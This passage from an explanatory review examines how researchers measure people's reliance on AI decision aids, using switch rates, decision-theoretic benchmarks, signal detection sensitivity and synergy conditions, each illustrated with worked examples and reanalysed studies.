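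People are often right to become more confident when the aid agrees with them. The invented participant's own answers are right on 80% of all trials, but on 72 of the 74 trials where the aid gives the same answer, so agreement should raise their confidence from 80% to 97%. The justified increase is smaller when the participant and the aid make the same mistakes. If the participant were also wrong on all ten trials that the aid gets wrong, the two would agree on 90 trials and be right on 80 of them, so confidence should rise only to 89%.

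One argument for leaving out trials where the person's first answer matched the AI's is that a rise in confidence doesn't show that the person relied on the AI too much. Ma and colleagues give the more practical reason that people tend to keep an answer once the AI has confirmed it. Final answers in these trials therefore vary little, and Schemmer and colleagues argue that a kept answer can't show whose judgement the person relied on.

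Confidence may be worth counting because it can affect what people do next. Across three experiments, Kourtidis and colleagues found that physicians who were confident in their first diagnosis sought less information, interpreted it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often. They suggest that physicians who see their own hypothesis on a list of suggestions may become more confident and stop questioning it. The first experiment offers little support for this. Certainty about the initial diagnosis fell slightly more with the list than without it, and physicians ordered about three tests per patient in both conditions. But these averages combine physicians who saw their own diagnosis on the list with any who did not, so they could hide opposite effects in the two groups.

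*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons for changing the category on the standard reporting scale were mixed, and included the AI pointing out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper interprets this as possible "passive reassurance", in which the AI affects how sure residents feel without making them look at the image again.

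Researchers can measure such effects by recording confidence before and after the advice. Reverberi and colleagues combined diagnosis and confidence into one nine-point scale, from certainty that a growth is not an adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancerous) to certainty that it is, with "uncertain" in the middle. The switch rate counts an endoscopist's move from 6 to 4 on this scale because the diagnosis changes, but it leaves out a larger move from 6 to 9, where the endoscopist becomes much surer of the same diagnosis.

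Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues had participants estimate the probability of re-arrest and measured how far they moved towards the algorithm's estimate. If a participant starts at 60%, sees an estimate of 78% and moves to 70%, they have covered 10 of the 18 points, or 56%, although their first and final estimates both predict re-arrest. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the algorithm's.

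Measures like these are most useful when reported separately alongside the switch rate, because a combined score would mix changed decisions with changes in how sure people feel. To find out whether people stop looking for errors, researchers can also measure the search directly, by recording how many tests a doctor orders or how long the doctor spends on the case after the advice.

### How earlier agreement affects later switching

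Trials on which the person and the aid agree can also influence how the person responds to later disagreements. Someone who doesn't know how accurate an aid is may judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin tested this in three experiments with the speed-dating task.

The first experiment had 301 participants, who each made 30 predictions. The first 20 predictions were about dates on which most people in the pilot had been confident and at least 80% had made the same prediction. The majority was right on 14 of these dates and wrong on six. The researchers created three models that were each right on 14 of the 20 dates but agreed with the majority to different degrees. To lower agreement without changing accuracy, they reversed a model's predictions in pairs, one on a date the majority got right and one on a date the majority got wrong.

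| Model | Dates on which it agreed with the majority | Average agreement with participants' first answers | Majority mistakes it avoided | Right majority answers it contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 45% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 67% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 14 |
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 90% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Participants never learned which predictions were right. They then judged ten more dates on which people were usually unsure and all three models made the same predictions. Participants switched more often if their model had agreed with them more in the first part (p = 0.006). The high- and low-agreement groups differed by about half a standard deviation in switch rate and a third in agreement rate. The trend was upward whether the model was right or wrong. Participants also thought the high-agreement model was more accurate and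 more competent, although it had made every mistake that most people made. The model that avoided all of those mistakes, and so could have corrected them, had the least influence.

The effect of earlier agreement depended on what participants knew about the model's accuracy. In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The model had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the dates. Participants switched more if the model had been more accurate, but earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Among people whose model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often seemed to switch less, although the difference could have been due to chance.

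Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. The arithmetic supports that inference. If a model is right on 80% of two-option trials and a person agrees with it on only half, the person was right on at most 70%. Someone who agreed with it on 80% of trials was right on at least 60% and possibly all of them.

In the third experiment, 402 people again received no information about accuracy, and the researchers varied whether agreements and disagreements with the model fell on dates that people were confident about. People who had agreed with the model on dates they were confident about relied on it less if they had also been confident when they disagreed with it. When the agreements had been on dates people were uncertain about, their confidence during disagreements made no significant difference. This result is less secure than the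 first because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model. To make them comparable, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most eight of 12 dates, but this selection may have made the groups differ in other ways.

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues found a weaker effect among 493 people predicting re-arrest. Without feedback, participants whose algorithm agreed with them on five of the ten hard cases later switched about nine percentage points more often than those whose algorithm agreed on one, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Agreement on nine cases did not clearly increase switching further, and agreement had no effect when people received feedback. The study differed from Lu and Yin's in ways that could explain the weaker result. It varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and it showed the algorithm's estimated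 probability alongside its yes-or-no prediction. It also divided participants among 18 conditions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Earlier agreement can therefore distort comparisons between aids. If one aid's advice happens to match its users' own answers on the early cases, people may switch to its advice more often later, even if both aids are equally accurate and give identical advice on the later cases. Randomising the order of cases for each person prevents an unusual run of early agreement from affecting a whole group. Researchers can also give everyone the same advice on a final set of cases and measure switching there, as Lu and Yin did, and report how often each group agreed with its aid beforehand. Telling people the aid's accuracy may weaken the effect of early agreement, but it will also change how much they rely on the aid.

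### Agreement between parts of the advice

People may also treat agreement within the advice as evidence that it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the November 2026 experiment with combined predictions, 240 people each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI made one assessment from photographs of the car, another from its specifications and a third from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two. The combined assessment was equally accurate whether the other two agreed or conflicted, so their agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct.

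| Separate assessments | What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Combined assessment only | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed | All three assessments | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Conflicted | Combined assessment only | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Conflicted | All three assessments | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Showing the separate assessments made almost no difference when they conflicted. The study used a one-stage design, so it has no switch rate, but the control-group estimator can compare people who saw the agreement with people who didn't. Of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against the advice, seeing the agreement changed about 32% when the advice was right and 33% when it was wrong. Seeing the agreement seems to have made people more likely to follow the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. The figure for wrong advice is less certain,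 because only eight of the cars had both agreement and a wrong assessment.

The participants' response might be reasonable elsewhere, since two assessments that agree are often more likely to be right. The participants received no feedback that could have shown them this was untrue here. But both assessments came from the same language model, which could have made the same mistake twice, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

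## How to tell whether a switch rate is too high or too low

The invented participant switched on 11 of 26 disagreements. The aid was right on 18 of the 26, so always switching would have produced 90 right answers instead of 87. By that comparison, the participant relied on the aid too little. But two of the 11 switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which most definitions count as overreliance, so the participant also seems to have switched too often.

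*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and colleagues, finds a contradiction in published research. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet researchers in several such studies traced the lost accuracy mostly to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right.

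### Judging a decision by what was known

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual definition of appropriate reliance "outcome-graded reliance". They imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this definition, following the AI is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

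Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which following the aid is appropriate if the aid is more likely than the person to be right. Whether a switch rate is too high or too low then depends on what the person knows. If the invented participant knows only that the aid is right more often, the best strategy is to switch every time, which gives 90% accuracy and can never beat the aid. To do better, the participant needs some way to recognize cases in which their own answer is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who normally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow because they know it tends to fail there.

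### The best possible use of the advice

Guo and colleagues define "reliance level" as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is the switch rate. They compare it with the switch rate of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.

The comparison needs two reference points, the rational baseline and the rational benchmark. The baseline is the best result from always choosing the same source, which in the running example is the aid, at 90%. The benchmark is the best result from choosing case by case, using all the available information.

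Suppose the aid marks its confidence on each case as high or low, and each right answer is worth the same:

| Aid's confidence | Disagreements | Aid right | Person right | Best choice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 14 | 2 | Switch | 14 |
| Low | 10 | 4 | 6 | Keep first answer | 6 |

Adding the 72 trials on which both were right from the start brings the benchmark to 92%. Reaching it requires switching in 16 of the 26 disagreements, a rate of 62%. The participant switched in 42% of them, and so underrelies on the aid by this definition.

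The rational decision-maker also switches from a right answer to a wrong one twice, because the aid is wrong on two of the 16 high-confidence disagreements. The resulting switch-to-wrong rate is 2 in 8, or 25%, the same as the participant's. The participant's two bad switches are not evidence of overreliance, because even the best available strategy loses two right answers.

The participant finishes five points below the benchmark. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result that someone could achieve at the participant's own switch rate. Someone with only 11 switches should use them all on high-confidence disagreements. On average, 9.625 of these switches would correct a mistake and 1.375 would give up a right answer, for an accuracy of 88.25%. This figure divides the five points in two:

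- Reliance loss is the cost of switching too rarely or too often. Here it is 92 − 88.25, or 3.75 points.
- Discrimination loss is the cost of switching on the wrong cases. Here it is 88.25 − 87, or 1.25 points.

The framework then divides both losses by the two-point gap between benchmark and baseline, giving 1.875 and 0.625. They add up to more than one because the participant does worse than the baseline. This scaling makes experiments easier to compare, but the scaled losses become very large and unstable when the benchmark is barely above the baseline.

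A person can have the right switch rate and still do badly. Someone who switched on 16 disagreements chosen at random would have no reliance loss, but their accuracy would be about 86%, one percentage point below the participant's. A switch rate can also be far from the benchmark's without lowering accuracy. If the aid were right on five of the ten low-confidence disagreements, switching on all of them would give the same accuracy as switching on none. Any rate from 62% to 100% could then be equally good, which is why Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs instead of in switch rates.

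*Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proves that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. Suppose another aid is right on only 85 trials, and that it and the participant are both right on 68 and disagree on 29. The aid marks 17 of the disagreements as high confidence and is right on 16 of them. It marks the other 12 as low confidence and is right on one. A participant who switches on the 17 and keeps their first answer on the 12 gets 68 + 16 + 11 = 95 right answers, three more than the best result with the 90%-accurate aid.

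### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments, and in each case it changed or added to the original conclusions.

In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan concluded that people followed the AI more and judged more accurately when it gave them more information. The reanalysis found that accepting every AI prediction would have been more accurate than almost every group. The benchmark was only slightly higher than this baseline because people working alone did little better than chance and could rarely correct the AI. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

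Among the groups that saw the AI's prediction, people who were also told its overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was the better judge. The figure was the same for every review, so it is hard to see how it could have done this. These participants gave no first answer, so the framework uses the distribution of human answers to each review instead, which makes the split between the two losses less direct than in a two-stage study.

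In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and co-workers had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. Bansal's group suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more, and they remained far below the benchmark. An explanation that only made people more cautious would therefore have helped little.

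These questions had four options, but the rational decision-maker can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's. When both are wrong, someone could in principle beat the benchmark by finding the right answer among the other options, so the benchmark is not a strict upper limit on such tasks.

The third experiment was Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton's 2021 study of re-arrest predictions. In the reanalysis, participants who answered before seeing the advice did better because their reliance loss was smaller, although their discrimination loss was slightly larger. This result is uncertain, because an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different estimate of the benchmark describes the opposite effect on reliance loss. But the reanalysis paper says that the two analyses agree, so the appendix may contain an error.

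In the same reanalysis, people scored better when they gave a probability of re-arrest than when they answered yes or no. The scoring rule could produce much of this difference, because it subtracts the squared error from one and treats yes as 100% and no as 0%. Someone who correctly believes that re-arrest is 60% likely will average 0.76 by reporting 60% but only 0.60 by answering yes.

### Overfitting the benchmark

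To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how often the aid is right in each kind of case. That is straightforward with a cue that takes two values, but every hotel review is different. If researchers treat each review as its own kind of case, the data contain only one correct answer for it, and the benchmark assumes that the rational decision-maker knows that answer in advance, which nobody could.

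In the running example, a decision-maker with this foresight would be wrong only on the two trials where person and aid were both wrong. The benchmark would rise from 92% to 98%, and the losses would change with it:

| Information assumed | Benchmark | Best result at 11 switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's confidence | 92% | 88.25% | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
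| Correct answer to each case | 98% | 91% | 7 points | 4 points |

Discrimination loss grows from a quarter of the total to more than a third, although the participant's behaviour hasn't changed.

Guo and colleagues treat the benchmark with foresight as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and tell the decision-maker only each case's group. More groups allow finer distinctions but leave fewer cases in each, so the estimate again begins to fit chance patterns. They choose the number of groups by testing the estimates on held-out data. Their main results use the upper bound, which tends to exaggerate losses, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions, including the large discrimination loss in the law-test experiment.

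### Switching as signal detection

The confidence cue is an external guide to good advice. Researchers can use signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, to measure how well a person tells good advice from bad, whatever means they use.

When researchers apply it to switching, the signal is right advice. The hit rate is then the same as RAIR, which is 0.50 for the invented participant, and the false-alarm rate is the switch-to-wrong rate, which is 0.25. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

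d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Since *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.25) is about −0.67, the participant's d′ is about 0.67. Someone who accepted right and wrong advice at the same rate would have a d′ of zero.

The theory assumes that people get a stronger or weaker impression that opposing advice is right, and that they switch when this impression passes a threshold. Correct advice makes a stronger impression on average, by d′ standard deviations. The threshold's position, called response bias or *c*, is minus half the sum of the two *z* values. The participant's *c* is 0.34, and a positive value means they are reluctant to switch.

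If the participant lowered the threshold without becoming any better at judging advice, both rates would rise:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Switch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 20% | 83.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 42% | 87.0% |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 55% | 88.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 73% | 89.9% |
| 0.94 | 0.81 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 90.0% |

With this sensitivity, the participant would do best by switching on about 90% of disagreements. They would then abandon four in five of their correct answers that the aid contradicts, and would be more accurate than the aid by less than half a percentage point. With a d′ of 2, the best switch rate would be about 72% and accuracy would reach 94%.

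The right switch rate therefore depends on what the person can use to distinguish good advice from bad:

| What guides the decision | Best switch rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's overall accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| The participant's own judgement (d′ = 0.67) | 90% | 90.4% |
| The aid's confidence | 62% | 92% |
| The correct answer to each case | 69% | 98% |

All four rates are above 42%, so we can safely conclude that the participant switches too rarely, but we can be much less certain about the size of the shortfall.

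Berger and colleagues used this model to explain differences between tasks. On the hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, accepting more advice would have helped even if people had become no better at judging it. On the book reviews, where both were accurate, people mainly needed to get better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

An individual's d′ is hard to measure. The participant's false-alarm rate comes from only eight trials, so the estimate of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.57, and the true value could easily be zero. If either rate is 0 or 1, d′ is infinite unless the researcher adjusts that rate. The formula also assumes that people's impressions of right advice vary as much as their impressions of wrong advice.

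### The accuracy possible at a given agreement rate

Without initial answers, researchers can't calculate hit and false-alarm rates directly. Schoeffer and colleagues, in a 2025 extension of their framework, work out what the agreement rate alone implies about accuracy. If *A* is the agreement rate, which they call adherence, and *q* is the aid's accuracy, then in a two-option task:

- the lowest possible accuracy is |*A* + *q* − 1|
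- the highest possible accuracy is 1 − |*A* − *q*|

The invented participant agrees with a 90%-accurate aid on 85 of 100 trials, so the participant's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It would be 95% if the 15 rejections included all ten pieces of wrong advice and only five pieces of right advice, and 75% if all 15 were rejections of right advice. The participant actually rejects six pieces of wrong advice and nine of right advice, which gives 87%.

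The formula also shows when agreement is certainly too low. To be more accurate than the aid, a person must agree with it on more than 2*q* − 1 of the trials, which is 80% for this aid. Someone with 80% accuracy who ignores the aid agrees with it on only 74% of trials, so they can't be more accurate than the aid, whichever trials they disagree on.

Two changes to a system can improve accuracy equally while having opposite effects on reliance. In one of the paper's examples, people agree with a 70%-accurate AI half the time and are right half the time. One kind of explanation lowers agreement to 30% and another raises it to 90%, but both raise accuracy to 60%. The people who agree 30% of the time reject all the wrong advice, while those who agree 90% of the time reject only correct advice and become more accurate only because they follow a fairly good AI more often.

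Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance by where accuracy falls within the possible range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The participant has an accuracy of 87% and a possible range of 75% to 95%, so they score (87 − 75) ÷ 20, or 0.6. The person who ignores the aid has an accuracy of 80% and a possible range of 64% to 84%, so they score 0.8 and appear to have used the advice better than the participant, even though they never looked at it.

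This happens because, when agreement is between 1 − *q* and *q*, the score equals the share of wrong advice the person rejects. The participant rejects six of the ten wrong recommendations, while the person working alone happens to disagree with eight. Like agreement with wrong advice, the score depends on both a person's own skill and their response to the aid. The paper also describes the score as independent of the AI's accuracy, although that accuracy is part of the formula. With an 80%-accurate aid, the same 85% agreement and 87% final accuracy would give a score of 0.73.

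The paper defines overreliance as agreement above the AI's accuracy and underreliance as agreement below it, which can bring back the original contradiction. It reanalyses a 2021 experiment by Han Liu and co-workers in which people followed an AI in 86% to 88% of cases. The AI was right about 67% of the time and the people about 61%. By the paper's definition, they relied on the AI too much. But they were no better than chance at choosing which advice to reject, so accepting all of it would have raised their accuracy by about six percentage points.

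In another of the reanalysed experiments, explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered agreement from 59.6% to 56.5%. This brought agreement closer to the AI's accuracy of 57.1%, but the accuracy of decisions fell from 59.5% to 58.0%.

Small studies can also mislead by chance. If an AI is right on seven of ten cases, and someone who can't tell good advice from bad follows it on seven, that person has an 18% chance of getting more cases right than the AI. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person follows it on 95, the chance is 31%. A few lucky rejections can therefore make a person who accepts nearly everything seem to improve on the AI.

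These calculations work only for two options, because with more, someone can reject wrong advice and still be wrong.

### When final answers beat both the person and the aid

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a simpler test for two-stage data. They define synergy as final accuracy higher than both the person's and the aid's. If nobody abandons a shared answer in a two-option task, they prove that synergy occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

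- Human correction: when people keep their own answer against the aid's, they are right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic correction: when people switch to the aid's answer, it is right more often than wrong.

The invented participant's switches were right 9 times out of 11, so the second condition holds and final accuracy exceeds the participant's own 80%. But only 6 of the 15 answers the participant kept were right, so the first condition fails and final accuracy stays below the aid's 90%.

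The conditions also show whether a switch rate is too high or too low. If most kept answers are wrong, the rate is too low, and always switching would give better results. If most switches are wrong, the rate is too high, and never switching would give better results. A switch rate that meets both conditions isn't necessarily ideal, because a person could do better than both sources and still be far from the benchmark.

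The first condition is equivalent to Schemmer and colleagues' condition for beating the aid. The new paper adds the second condition, proves that both are necessary, and extends the result to people who abandon shared answers. For these people, the net gain from each kind of correction must exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

It also shows that RAIR and RSR can both exceed 50% without synergy. If the participant had corrected one more mistake, RAIR would be 56% and RSR 75%, but accuracy would be only 88%. Synergy can also occur when the two rates aren't both above 50%. Clinicians rating ulcerative colitis rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it, yet did better than both the AI and their own first answers.

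The paper reports how often each pattern occurred in seven studies, including that one. The table gives rates calculated from those counts. Its last column is final accuracy minus the accuracy of the clinicians alone or the AI, whichever was higher.

| Study | AI right in disagreements | Switch rate | Switches that were right | Kept answers that were right | d′ | Gain over the better of the two |
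|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 56% | 13% | 69% | 46% | 0.33 | −3.0 points |
| Heart traces | 68% | 32% | 86% | 41% | 0.83 | −3.6 points |
| Bleeding risk | 68% | 30% | 83% | 39% | 0.68 | −5.6 points |
| Bowel inflammation | 57% | 26% | 75% | 49% | 0.62 | −0.5 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | 45% | 27% | 55% | 59% | 0.34 | +1.6 points |
| Colonoscopy | 42% | 53% | 60% | 79% | 1.08 | +3.4 points |
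| Spinal X-rays | 48% | 44% | 88% | 83% | 2.15 | +9.4 points |

In the four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and most of the answers that clinicians kept against its advice were wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The switch rates don't fit that explanation well, because clinicians switched on only 13% to 32% of disagreements, although the AI was right in more than half of them. They would have been more accurate if they had always switched.

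Synergy is also harder to achieve with a strong AI for a simpler reason. If the AI is right in 68% of disagreements, people who choose at random which of their answers to keep will be right on only 32% of those they keep. To be right on half, people have to be fairly selective. The clinicians reading heart traces were better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of 0.83) than those rating ulcerative colitis (0.34). But only the colitis group achieved synergy, because the AI they worked with was weaker than they were.

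The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain even though the orthopaedists abandoned 26 answers that the AI had confirmed, 16 of which were right. Those 26 switches make up 9% of all decisions, more than the 5% implied by the earlier analysis of influence. The study's size is unclear, because the counts add up to 288 decisions but seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would make only 84.

The two conditions depend on people's final answers, so researchers can't check them until people have decided. Researchers can use them to explain where a gain came from, but not to predict whether a new aid will produce one.

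### Knowledge and payoffs that people lack

One objection to all of these benchmarks is that participants may not know what the rational decision-maker knows. The invented participant would need to know that the aid is right in 90% of cases and that their own accuracy is 80%. Suppose they believe the aid is right in only 70% of cases. If errors are independent, they would expect the aid to be right in 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, of disagreements, so their best strategy would be never to switch. A participant who never switched for this reason would show a large reliance loss even though they reasoned correctly from a false belief.

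In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) accept a version of this objection, although two of them helped develop the reliance framework. They argue that an experiment can show biased decisions only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

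Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants know that the AI's predictions are 80% accurate and see its confidence in each one. But nobody tells them how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure takes into account which outcome the AI has predicted. They can't calculate the chance of a delay, so the researchers can't conclude that people who followed wrong advice relied on it too much.

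The same problem affects the hotel-review experiment, where only one of the groups that Guo and colleagues reanalysed learned how accurate the AI was. The others may have underused it because they had no reason to think it was so much better than they were. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the group that knew the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as the heatmap group.

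Hullman and colleagues suggest measuring beliefs as well as decisions. They distinguish four ways to fall short of the best decision: starting with the wrong beliefs, misreading the information on the screen, updating beliefs incorrectly, and choosing badly given those beliefs. A researcher could ask the participant how likely the aid is to be right in each disagreement. If the participant says 37% and keeps their own answer, the decision is consistent with their belief, and the belief needs correcting. If they say 69% and still don't switch, the reason is something other than that belief.

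The objection limits what we can conclude about a person from a benchmark, but accuracy is still lost. A hospital whose doctors' final accuracy is five points below the benchmark has a reason to act, whether the doctors reason badly or nobody has told them how good the software is. Training is the right remedy in the first case, and better information in the second.

The right switch rate also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The examples so far treat all mistakes as equally bad, so switching makes sense whenever the aid is more likely to be right than the person. But suppose missing a fracture is five times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who sees a fracture when the aid reports none should switch only if the aid has more than a five in six chance of being right. A doctor who sees no fracture when the aid reports one should switch if that chance is more than one in six.

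In the running example with the confidence cue, the aid is right in 87.5% of high-confidence disagreements and 40% of low-confidence ones. If those figures hold for both directions of disagreement, the first doctor should switch only when confidence is high, while the second should always switch. The best overall switch rate then depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. A researcher who scored every mistake equally would count the second doctor's low-confidence switches as overreliance, although they are the right decisions for the patients.
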